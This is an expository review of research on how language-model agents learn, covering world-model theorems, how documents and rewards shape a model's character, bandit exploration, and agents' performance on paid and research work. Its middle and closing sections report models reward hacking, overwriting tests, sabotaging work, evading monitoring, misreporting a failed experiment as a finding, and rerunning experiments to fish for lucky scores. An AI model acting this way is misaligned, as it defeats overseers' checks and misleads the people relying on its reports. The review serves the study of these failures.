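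A model can benefit from predicting the results of actions it didn't choose, since the ALFWorld gains in Early Experience came from actions drawn at random. The two weakest results in the table come from predicting the results of another agent's actions, but the random actions in Early Experience showed what happens when an agent departs from the expert. That may matter more than who picked the actions.

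The length of the outputs is another possible reason. ALFWorld usually returns a sentence or two after each action. For WebShop, Zhang and colleagues had the model predict a short summary of each page instead of the full page, and for a search task they switched to summaries after full documents gave worse results. ECHO uses raw terminal output but gives it a weight of only 0.05, and Meta's team dropped half of the outputs. If NVIDIA's run gave full weight to every token of every file dump, the outputs could easily have outweighed the agent's own actions, which tend to be much shorter. None of the studies varies length and weight separately, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

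### What a capable agent must contain

A capable agent may have to know what its actions cause, even if predicting outcomes is an unreliable way to train one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem covers any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, however it was trained.

The proof extracts the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a repair robot can either fix a machine or fetch an engineer. If it reliably picks the option more likely to work, its choice reveals which one that is. By offering many such choices and adjusting the goals until the robot changes its mind, an observer can estimate the probability that a given action has a given result. The error in each estimate is at most

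|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the estimate. The number n is the most subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal of up to n subgoals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for an agent that can handle 51 subgoals, and 0.053 for one that can handle 201. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. But even a capable agent may know little about unlikely disasters. If an action destroys data once in a thousand times, the limit on the error for 51 subgoals is about 0.007, nearly seven times the true probability.

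The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states, rules that don't change and a route from every state to every other. The last condition fails when an agent can delete the only copy of a database. The agent must also see the whole state and always act the same way in the same situation. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent need not contain such a model if it pursues only immediate results rather than planning ahead.

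A coding agent sees only the files it opens and usually picks its actions with some randomness, so it doesn't meet either of the last two conditions. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) extends the result to partly hidden environments that an observer can reset, provided the agent is optimal on a rich enough set of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states and randomness, and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

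The theorem is compatible with the finding that GRPO raised success without improving the prediction of terminal output, because it applies only to agents with broad competence. For an agent that achieves goals of up to 11 subgoals 5% as often as the best possible agent, the error limit at P = 0.5 is 1, which any prediction satisfies. The theorem also concerns knowledge that an observer could work out from the agent's choices, and an agent could have that knowledge without being able to write out the terminal's next message. The agent could have acquired it from text, demonstrations or rewards, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer training the agent to predict outcomes.

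## Whether reading about an agent makes a model behave like one

An agent can know what its actions cause and still aim for the wrong result. In the page-count repair, rounding the division up removes the test failure, but so does changing the expected value or deleting the test. All three edits take the same skill with files and commands. Which one an agent chooses depends on the kind of agent it is, particularly whether it aims for correct page counts or only for a passing test. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent collects a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend, as it would by making either of the last two edits.

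A model might pick up such aims from text even if it learns its skills elsewhere. If Andreas is right that predicting text teaches a model to represent many kinds of writer, then reading about a particular agent, or about AI systems in general, could affect which kind of writer it acts as.

### Chatbots known only from descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a model could read about a safety test during training and later use that information to pass it. As a simple stand-in, they invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their answers. Then they asked the model how Pangolin would answer an ordinary question written in English. To succeed, the model had to reply in German without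 first writing out any reasoning.

When the training data repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They don't know why paraphrases help. A model may be able to memorise one sentence as a string of words, whereas 300 different sentences have little in common except the fact itself.

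Larger models did better in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, when the training data also included descriptions and sample answers for three other chatbots. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, so the larger ones were mostly better at acting on them. Models did worse when they had to combine facts, and the best scored 9% when the prompt mentioned only the company that made a chatbot and the company and the chatbot's habit appeared in separate documents.

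These results show that a description can change a model's behaviour without a demonstration. But GPT-3 could already write German, so it learned when to use an existing ability rather than gaining a new one. Each test also required only one reply, which is very different from pursuing a goal over many steps.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) used a similar design to study the reverse inference, from examples of a chatbot's behaviour to facts the model had read about that chatbot. If a model can make both inferences, training it on one trait of a character might bring out the character's other traits.

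Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this with newer models. They had a language model write 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They mixed the documents with ordinary web text and trained two models to predict the combined text. Afterwards, neither model discouraged friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers in the rubber-duck style. None of the answers concerned friendship, but the models began urging users to let their friendships fade.

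Across the three characters and two models, the trait missing from the fine-tuning data appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions about it. It did not appear in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. The effect was fairly specific. Another character, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. After fine-tuning on an interest in chemistry instead, the wish for conquest appeared in only 10% of replies.

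Some of this specificity may come directly from the documents. The instructions for writing the documents about a third character, who likes owls and acacia trees, included the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The tests were also small, with ten questions per trait and ten replies to each, but the gap between no effect before fine-tuning and a large one afterwards is hard to explain by chance. Reading about a character can therefore determine how later training changes a model's behaviour, even when the reading alone doesn't change it.

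### Documents about cheating

Fictional chatbots are easy to study, but developers care more about what a model learns from text about itself. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a report of preliminary work at Anthropic in 2025, wrote two sets of documents about the company's model, Claude. In one set, Claude often engages in reward hacking. In the other, it never does. Both sets discuss the behaviour without demonstrating it. The team continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The table gives the share of responses that a language model classified as reward hacking:

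| Model | No added documents | Claude cheats | Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The documents nearly doubled the rate in these two models, but the second-largest model cheated no more after reading that Claude cheats. Blatant cheating stayed rare. When Haiku could see the code that would grade its program, it tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases after reading about a cheating Claude, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

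The models' written reasoning changed more than their actions. In the largest model, the share of responses that reasoned about how to obtain reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the documents about cheating, and from 0.5% to 2.2% after the documents in which Claude never cheats. Hu and colleagues think the second increase occurred because some of those documents included the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

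Much of the effect disappeared when the team trained Haiku further with methods like those used for commercial assistants. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or nearly zero. Small increases in subtler cheating remained, though some may be noise. The effects persisted more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and the team thinks this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers.

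A tendency that fine-tuning had suppressed could also return. In another experiment, fine-tuned models reasoned very little about reward until they were trained in a toy environment that rewarded cheating. All of them then cheated more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. As with Ducky, earlier reading affected the results of later training.

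### How the pretraining corpus portrays AI

The models that Hu and colleagues trained on their documents had already learned from a great deal of text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) controlled the whole corpus by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained others on ordinary text plus about 1% of added documents in which AI systems face a dilemma and choose either the action their developers would want or a misaligned one, which goes against the developers' intentions.

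The test consisted of similar dilemmas, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before and after identical fine-tuning as a chat assistant. The prompts used after fine-tuning also included a statement that the model was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

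| Text about AI in the corpus | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned examples added at the end | 1% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit persisted after fine-tuning. It also extended to dilemmas the team had written no documents about, where the rate before fine-tuning fell from 40% to 6%. The models with added good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

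The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so 45% and 51% may reflect little more than guessing. The 74% is clearly above chance, but it comes from a model that read its examples in the last billion tokens before fine-tuning. The model that read misaligned examples throughout did better after fine-tuning than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

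Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting. The models were too weak to work as agents, and the fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning on tasks. The added documents closely resembled the test questions, while stories about kind AI companions had little effect. The models may therefore have learned which answer suits this kind of dilemma without acquiring a general character.

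### Learning a character from rewards

Rewards can change a model's character without any text describing the change. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging work, although the training rewarded only the cheating. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks.

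Text still played a part, because the researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat. Berglund and colleagues separated the two contributions in a toy experiment. They asked a small LLaMA model to write a film review as Pangolin would, and rewarded each review y by

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · German(y)

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and German(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. Models that had never read about Pangolin's German learned to write cheerful English reviews and earned an average of 0.95. Models that had read about it were answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and earned 9.16. The description led the model to try German at all, and the reward then turned it into a habit.

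*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what the assistant is like. This would explain why learning to cheat on tests can lead to sabotage. Someone who secretly cheats on a test is more likely than most people to be dishonest elsewhere, so rewarding the cheating also strengthens other traits that go with it.

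If this account is right, the spread should depend on how the prompt presents the task. If the prompt openly allows cheating, a model that cheats is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that wording the prompt this way reduced the spread, although the model still learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread and the effect of the wording in a simple public environment, with four or five training runs in each setting.

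Studies disagree about whether documents can do the same job. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated the spread with documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character. But *Shallow Beliefs* reports that documents failed to prevent it, even though the model's answers suggested it had adopted the intended belief. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. A model may be able to repeat a belief without using it to interpret its own rewarded actions, whereas the wording of the prompt is in its context each time it acts.

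Training on rewards doesn't always produce a generally malicious character. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers describe training a large model in 80 environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task.

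### Strength, persistence and inspection

No study has compared documents and rewards on the same measure of behavior, but rewards seem to have the stronger effect on actions. The documents about Claude changed the rate of mild cheating by a few percentage points, while rewards led a model to carry out long sequences of harmful actions. *Alignment Pretraining* found much larger effects from documents, but it measured answers to multiple-choice questions rather than actions.

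Habits learned from rewards may also last longer and depend less on their original cause. After the film-review experiment, the LLaMA model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, although its descriptions linked German only to Pangolin. Ordinary later training, by contrast, removed the worst effects in the experiments with Claude documents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since nobody has tested whether equally heavy training with the right rewards would remove both kinds of effect.

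Documents are easier to inspect before training, because developers can search a corpus for descriptions of AI systems. But checking documents one at a time can miss a harmful link that no single document contains. In a further experiment, Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of replies, although no document connected ducks with whisky.

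Inspecting the model after it has read the documents is also hard, because its behaviour may not have changed yet. One possible check is to ask the model to show a harmless trait and see which other traits appear. When Hahm and colleagues instructed their models to show the first trait, with no fine-tuning, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of replies. They could also prevent the second trait from emerging by training the model against it beforehand, but only because they knew which trait to target.

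When a model is trained with rewards, developers can read the attempts that earned them, so they have a good chance of spotting cheating. Its effects on the model's behaviour elsewhere are harder to find. A chat test would have missed much of the misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in agent tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the problem hidden until a particular context triggers it.

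### Portraying an agent and having a goal

If a model acts like Ducky after reading about Ducky, it might have acquired Ducky's aims or it might only be portraying a character. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the pseudonym janus, argues for portrayal by comparing a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine what a person does next but don't have that person's goals, and they apply equally to a rock. Similarly, a model trained to predict text can generate a villain, a hero and the weather around them. The essay calls the model a simulator and the things it generates simulacra.

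The essay gives two main reasons to think the model itself has no stake in what its characters want. First, a good prediction often goes against a character's interests, as when an ambitious villain fails through overconfidence. Second, pretraining gives the model no incentive to steer events, because its predictions never affect the text it reads next. Sutton similarly claims that prediction alone gives a system no goal, but he treats this as a weakness, while the essay presents it as a possible way to avoid some dangers of goal-directed AI.

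*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to chatbots that appear to want to survive. People in stories and conversations usually want to live, so a model that continues human-like dialogue will often produce text expressing that wish. On this view, the text does not come from an entity with its own need for self-preservation.

*Simulators* itself raises the obvious objection that actions are what matter. If a coding agent deletes a company's database while portraying a vengeful employee, the data is just as lost as if the model had wanted revenge. People deciding what access to give an agent therefore can't rely on the distinction between portraying a motive and having one for protection.

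Whether the aims belong to a character or to the network itself matters for predicting what the agent will do in a new situation. Changing the character should change the agent's conduct if the aims are the character's, but a goal the network has acquired should persist across characters. The argument that a model has no incentive to steer events is weaker for today's agents than for the models of 2022, because practice with rewards does give a model that incentive.

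Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities between these two. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to a new character whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would pursue the goal of holding the user's attention, even though none of the characters had that goal.

Some of their evidence favours portrayal as the explanation. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI that its training almost certainly never rewarded. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a model fresh from pretraining might, instead of writing the poem.

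Another of their tests is harder to explain by saying that the model is only portraying the assistant. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will solve a dice problem or plan the poisoning of a city's water, and stopped just before the result. When asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Later training had therefore affected text outside the assistant's lines. The network might have preferences of its own, or the assistant's traits might have leaked into everything it writes. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

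A stronger test would take a model that had learned to cheat for reward and give it a series of roles, including some, such as an honest auditor, that would lose by cheating. If the model kept steering towards a high score in every role, the goal would be unlikely to belong to just one character. But a habit can also carry over from role to role without serving any goal, as it did when the LLaMA model answered in German under other chatbots' names. So researchers would also need to block the cheat that the model had practised. A model with only a habit would keep trying the blocked cheat or stop, while a model with a goal would look for another way to get the score.

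## The gap between knowing what to do and doing it

An agent looking for another way to a high score has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Researchers call it exploration when an agent chooses an action partly for what it will reveal. Published writing contains few examples of exploration, since few people would write about a command they ran only to see what it did. If agents learn mainly from polished text, exploration should be one of their weak points.

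### Five buttons

The five-armed slot machine that Ortega and colleagues used is a multi-armed bandit, the standard test of exploration. Each arm pays out at its own fixed rate, which the player doesn't know and can learn about only by pulling that arm. The player therefore has to choose between using the arm that looks best so far and learning more about another.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave bandits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly as a row of buttons to press. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. A greedy player would press each button once and from then on press whichever had the best average. Suppose the best button pays nothing on its first press and another button pays. The best button's average is now zero. The other button's average can shrink but never reach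 zero, so the greedy player never goes back. The chance of this happening is

0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 0.35

so a greedy player loses the best button for good in at least a third of games, however long they last.

GPT-4 behaved much like this with the simplest prompt. In more than 60% of 20 games of 500 presses each, it stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it. With some other combinations of model and prompt, the model failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often.

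Only one of the combinations the researchers tried explored well. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the list of past presses with a summary giving a count and an average for each button. GPT-4 then earned about as much as Thompson sampling, but it failed when the researchers put the raw list back into the same prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a summary is much harder to write for complex tasks. For example, a half-finished software repair has no obvious averages to calculate.

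### Calculating one answer and choosing another

A model might fail to explore because it doesn't know how, or because it doesn't use what it knows. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models tried an average of 6.5 different buttons, and the smallest tried four. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses.

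The researchers then told the largest model to follow an established algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It gives every button a score, and a common version is

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 20 presses, a button with an average of 0.6 from ten presses scores 1.37, and a button with an average of 0.5 from two presses scores 2.23, so the algorithm picks the less familiar one. Untried buttons always come first.

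The model wrote out the algorithm and calculated the scores before each press. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it took the greedy option, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

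A shortage of exploration in text doesn't fully explain this result. An author who calculates that button seven is best will normally recommend it, so a model that predicts text well should do the same. Something else must have biased the model towards familiar buttons, possibly the list of past presses and rewards in its prompt.

The smallest model clearly had a problem of that kind. When the researchers filled its history with repeated presses of one button, it pressed that button again 96% of the time, even if the button gave low rewards. The largest model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues compare this to a known fault of behaviour cloning, in which a policy copies its previous action. De Haan and colleagues' learners did this when they could see what the expert had just done.

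### What made the models explore

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on bandits with reinforcement learning, which helped modestly. After a dip early in training, the smallest model ended up trying about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. It also copied the most frequent button less, with the rate falling from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repeats. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Ordinary rewards had evidently encouraged exploration only weakly, probably because pressing a decent button again earns a reward immediately. The researchers had measured the knowing-doing gap in the largest model, which they did not train in these main experiments, so the evidence that exploration improved is stronger than the evidence that the gap narrowed.

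Training on records worked better than training on rewards. After the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm, it did about as well as UCB itself. This fits the theory of self-delusion, because UCB bases its choices only on results that are also in the record, so the choices contain no hidden information. The result is direct experimental evidence that a model can learn to explore from interaction records, at least when the test closely resembles the training games. It doesn't prove that missing records caused the original failure, since the same training could also have overridden a faulty tendency with another cause.

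Weak perception can't explain this failure, because the buttons were presented as text. The lack of learning after deployment can't explain it either, because everything the agent needed to learn fitted in its prompt. Poor judgement also looks unlikely for the largest model. It nearly matched UCB when the researchers made it try every button once at the start, so it could choose well once it had the information.

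Limits on memory and calculation are harder to dismiss as a cause. GPT-4 needed a summary of its own history to explore well. Schmied and colleagues found that raising the reasoning allowed per button press from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter one. Models may explore too little partly because they can't keep track of what they don't yet know.

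### Newer models

Much of the later work has looked for ways to supply what prompting alone doesn't. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites Arumugam and Griffiths, who had a language model carry out an algorithm related to Thompson sampling step by step. This worked much better than relying on a prompt to produce exploration.

Models without such help still showed the problem in 2026. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes models that learned slowly from results and stuck to their choices in games with two buttons. When one button paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, they rarely rechecked the worse one. According to the paper, they also switched too little when both buttons paid out 25% of the time. That second criticism seems harsh because switching between equal buttons can't raise the reward, although the models had no way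 of knowing the buttons were equal. Making the models' outputs more random changed how their behaviour looked but not the strategy behind it.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a setting closer to real research. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. A language model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared these ratings with the choices that followed. Higher ratings did not correlate with rarer choices or with choices that differed more from earlier ones, and they correlated only weakly with covering new ground. Written reasoning strengthened the bias against exploring in this setting, whereas it had helped the Gemma models try more buttons.

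Once the model had a tool that estimates uncertainty, all three relationships became positive. The tool did a similar job to the summary that helped GPT-4. A plausible explanation is that text teaches a model to write "let's try something new", which is a common phrase, but choosing something that is actually new requires comparing it with everything tried so far. The study would support this inference more strongly if it had also compared models trained with and without records of exploration.

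The strongest evidence that the gap can close comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. An agent can hardly do well on it without learning what its actions do. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 99.9%. According to a blog post by the software company MindStudio, OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that the older models in its chart did not have. The adapter apparently preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. If the adapter made a large difference, the older models failed partly for lack of memory, which a change to the harness could fix without new training data.

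Models have also improved quickly at other games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But a game responds immediately and lets a player start again. In biochemistry, an agent may be able to run only a few experiments to search a huge number of candidates, so it has to choose what to explore much more carefully.

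### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real, paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

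The amount of human writing about freelance work can't have grown much in 13 months, so more passive text is unlikely to have caused the rise. But newer models may learn more from the same text, and developers also changed their harnesses, their training environments and the amount of computation spent on each task. The scores don't show how much each change contributed, but the rise does mean that the low score in 2025 did not reflect a fixed limit of systems first trained to predict text.

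The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. But the requirements they missed may be the hardest, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

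In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own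 output to better work by people.

### Why an agent might keep its first draft

Models may rely on their first attempts because the text they learn from contains few records of people correcting their work. Published articles are mostly final drafts, so a model that reads millions of them still sees very little revision. Papers also rarely describe a pilot experiment ruined by a wrong setting, so a model has few examples of a researcher realising that a surprising result was a mistake.

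However, the models' preference for their own work suggests another cause. An agent that rates its first draft above a better human version has no reason to revise it. More examples of people revising wouldn't help much unless they also taught the agent to recognise what was wrong. A researcher could check this by telling the agent which faults a human reviewer found. If the second draft then met the standard, that would show that the agent could revise well enough but had judged its first draft poorly.

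Reward design could produce the same behaviour. If training scores only the finished result, and the first version often passes, revising brings no extra reward. In work without an automatic test, the score may come from another model with similar preferences, which would reward drafts that a human editor would reject. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch's results don't test it, because they come from finished models whose training rewards are not public.

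Weak perception could plausibly explain the cluttered chart, since the agent may not notice crowding that a person sees at a glance. Current models can use a screen well enough for many purposes, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0. But finding the right button on a form takes less visual judgement than deciding that a chart is too crowded.

The Epoch designer also had an advantage unrelated to general ability. Someone who has made charts for the same colleagues for months has probably had many of them corrected. The agent saw finished charts but not the corrections, and its weights stayed fixed while it worked. Sutton and Javed would call this a failure to learn after deployment, but it could equally be a lack of information. Putting the designer's past drafts and corrections in the agent's prompt would help distinguish these explanations.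 If that were enough to fix the charts, the agent would not have needed to learn from corrections of its own.

Memory seems less important for the chart, which is a small task. It could matter for the pilot experiment, because the agent had chosen the token limit itself and may no longer have taken it into account when interpreting the results.

### Software and work with fewer records

Hong and colleagues found that agents generally did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 became good enough at one basic charting task that Epoch dropped it from the test and partly automated it. The kinds of work also differ in what they leave behind:

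| Work | What people publish | Records of work in progress | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code and documentation | Commits, pull requests, agents' logs | Tests |
| Formal mathematics | Theorems and proofs | Few by people, many by programs such as AlphaProof | Proof checkers |
| Graphic design | Finished graphics | Few rejected drafts | None for clarity |
| Research planning | Papers | Few abandoned plans | None before the experiments |

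Experiments support a link between records and performance within software, where Singhal and colleagues compared training with and without trajectories, and within bandit problems, where Schmied and colleagues trained on UCB games. But nobody in these studies trained one model on designers' drafts and another only on their finished graphics, so the claim that missing records explain poor design is an inference from the pattern in the table. There are other possible reasons why agents are best at software, the field with the most complete records. Software tasks usually have more precisely stated goals, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to spend more on coding agents than on agents that design charts.

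Differences between companies also matter. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Both companies can draw on the same public proofs and code, and both fields have automatic checks, so the different rankings in the two fields probably reflect what each company chose to do with that material, including any private data it added.

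Machine-learning research has papers, public code and numerical scores, which makes it a harder case for the idea that records and checks are enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two agents to invent a training technique as good as the recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have copied earlier methods. Its technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous count, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

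Both agents also repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This problem comes more from reward design than from missing records. When an automatic score is partly random, an agent can get a better score by repeating a useless experiment, and an agent that has learned to maximise scores may do so. Tests of a simple repair are harder to exploit this way because they usually give the same result each time.

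Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, and they still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's decision looks like GPT-4 giving up on the best button after some unlucky presses, but it may have a different cause. A button either gives a reward or doesn't, whereas a new training method can fail because of one wrong setting among dozens. The method's developers would have learned from failed runs which settings matter, and a paper seldom describes those runs in enough detail for a reader to avoid repeating them.
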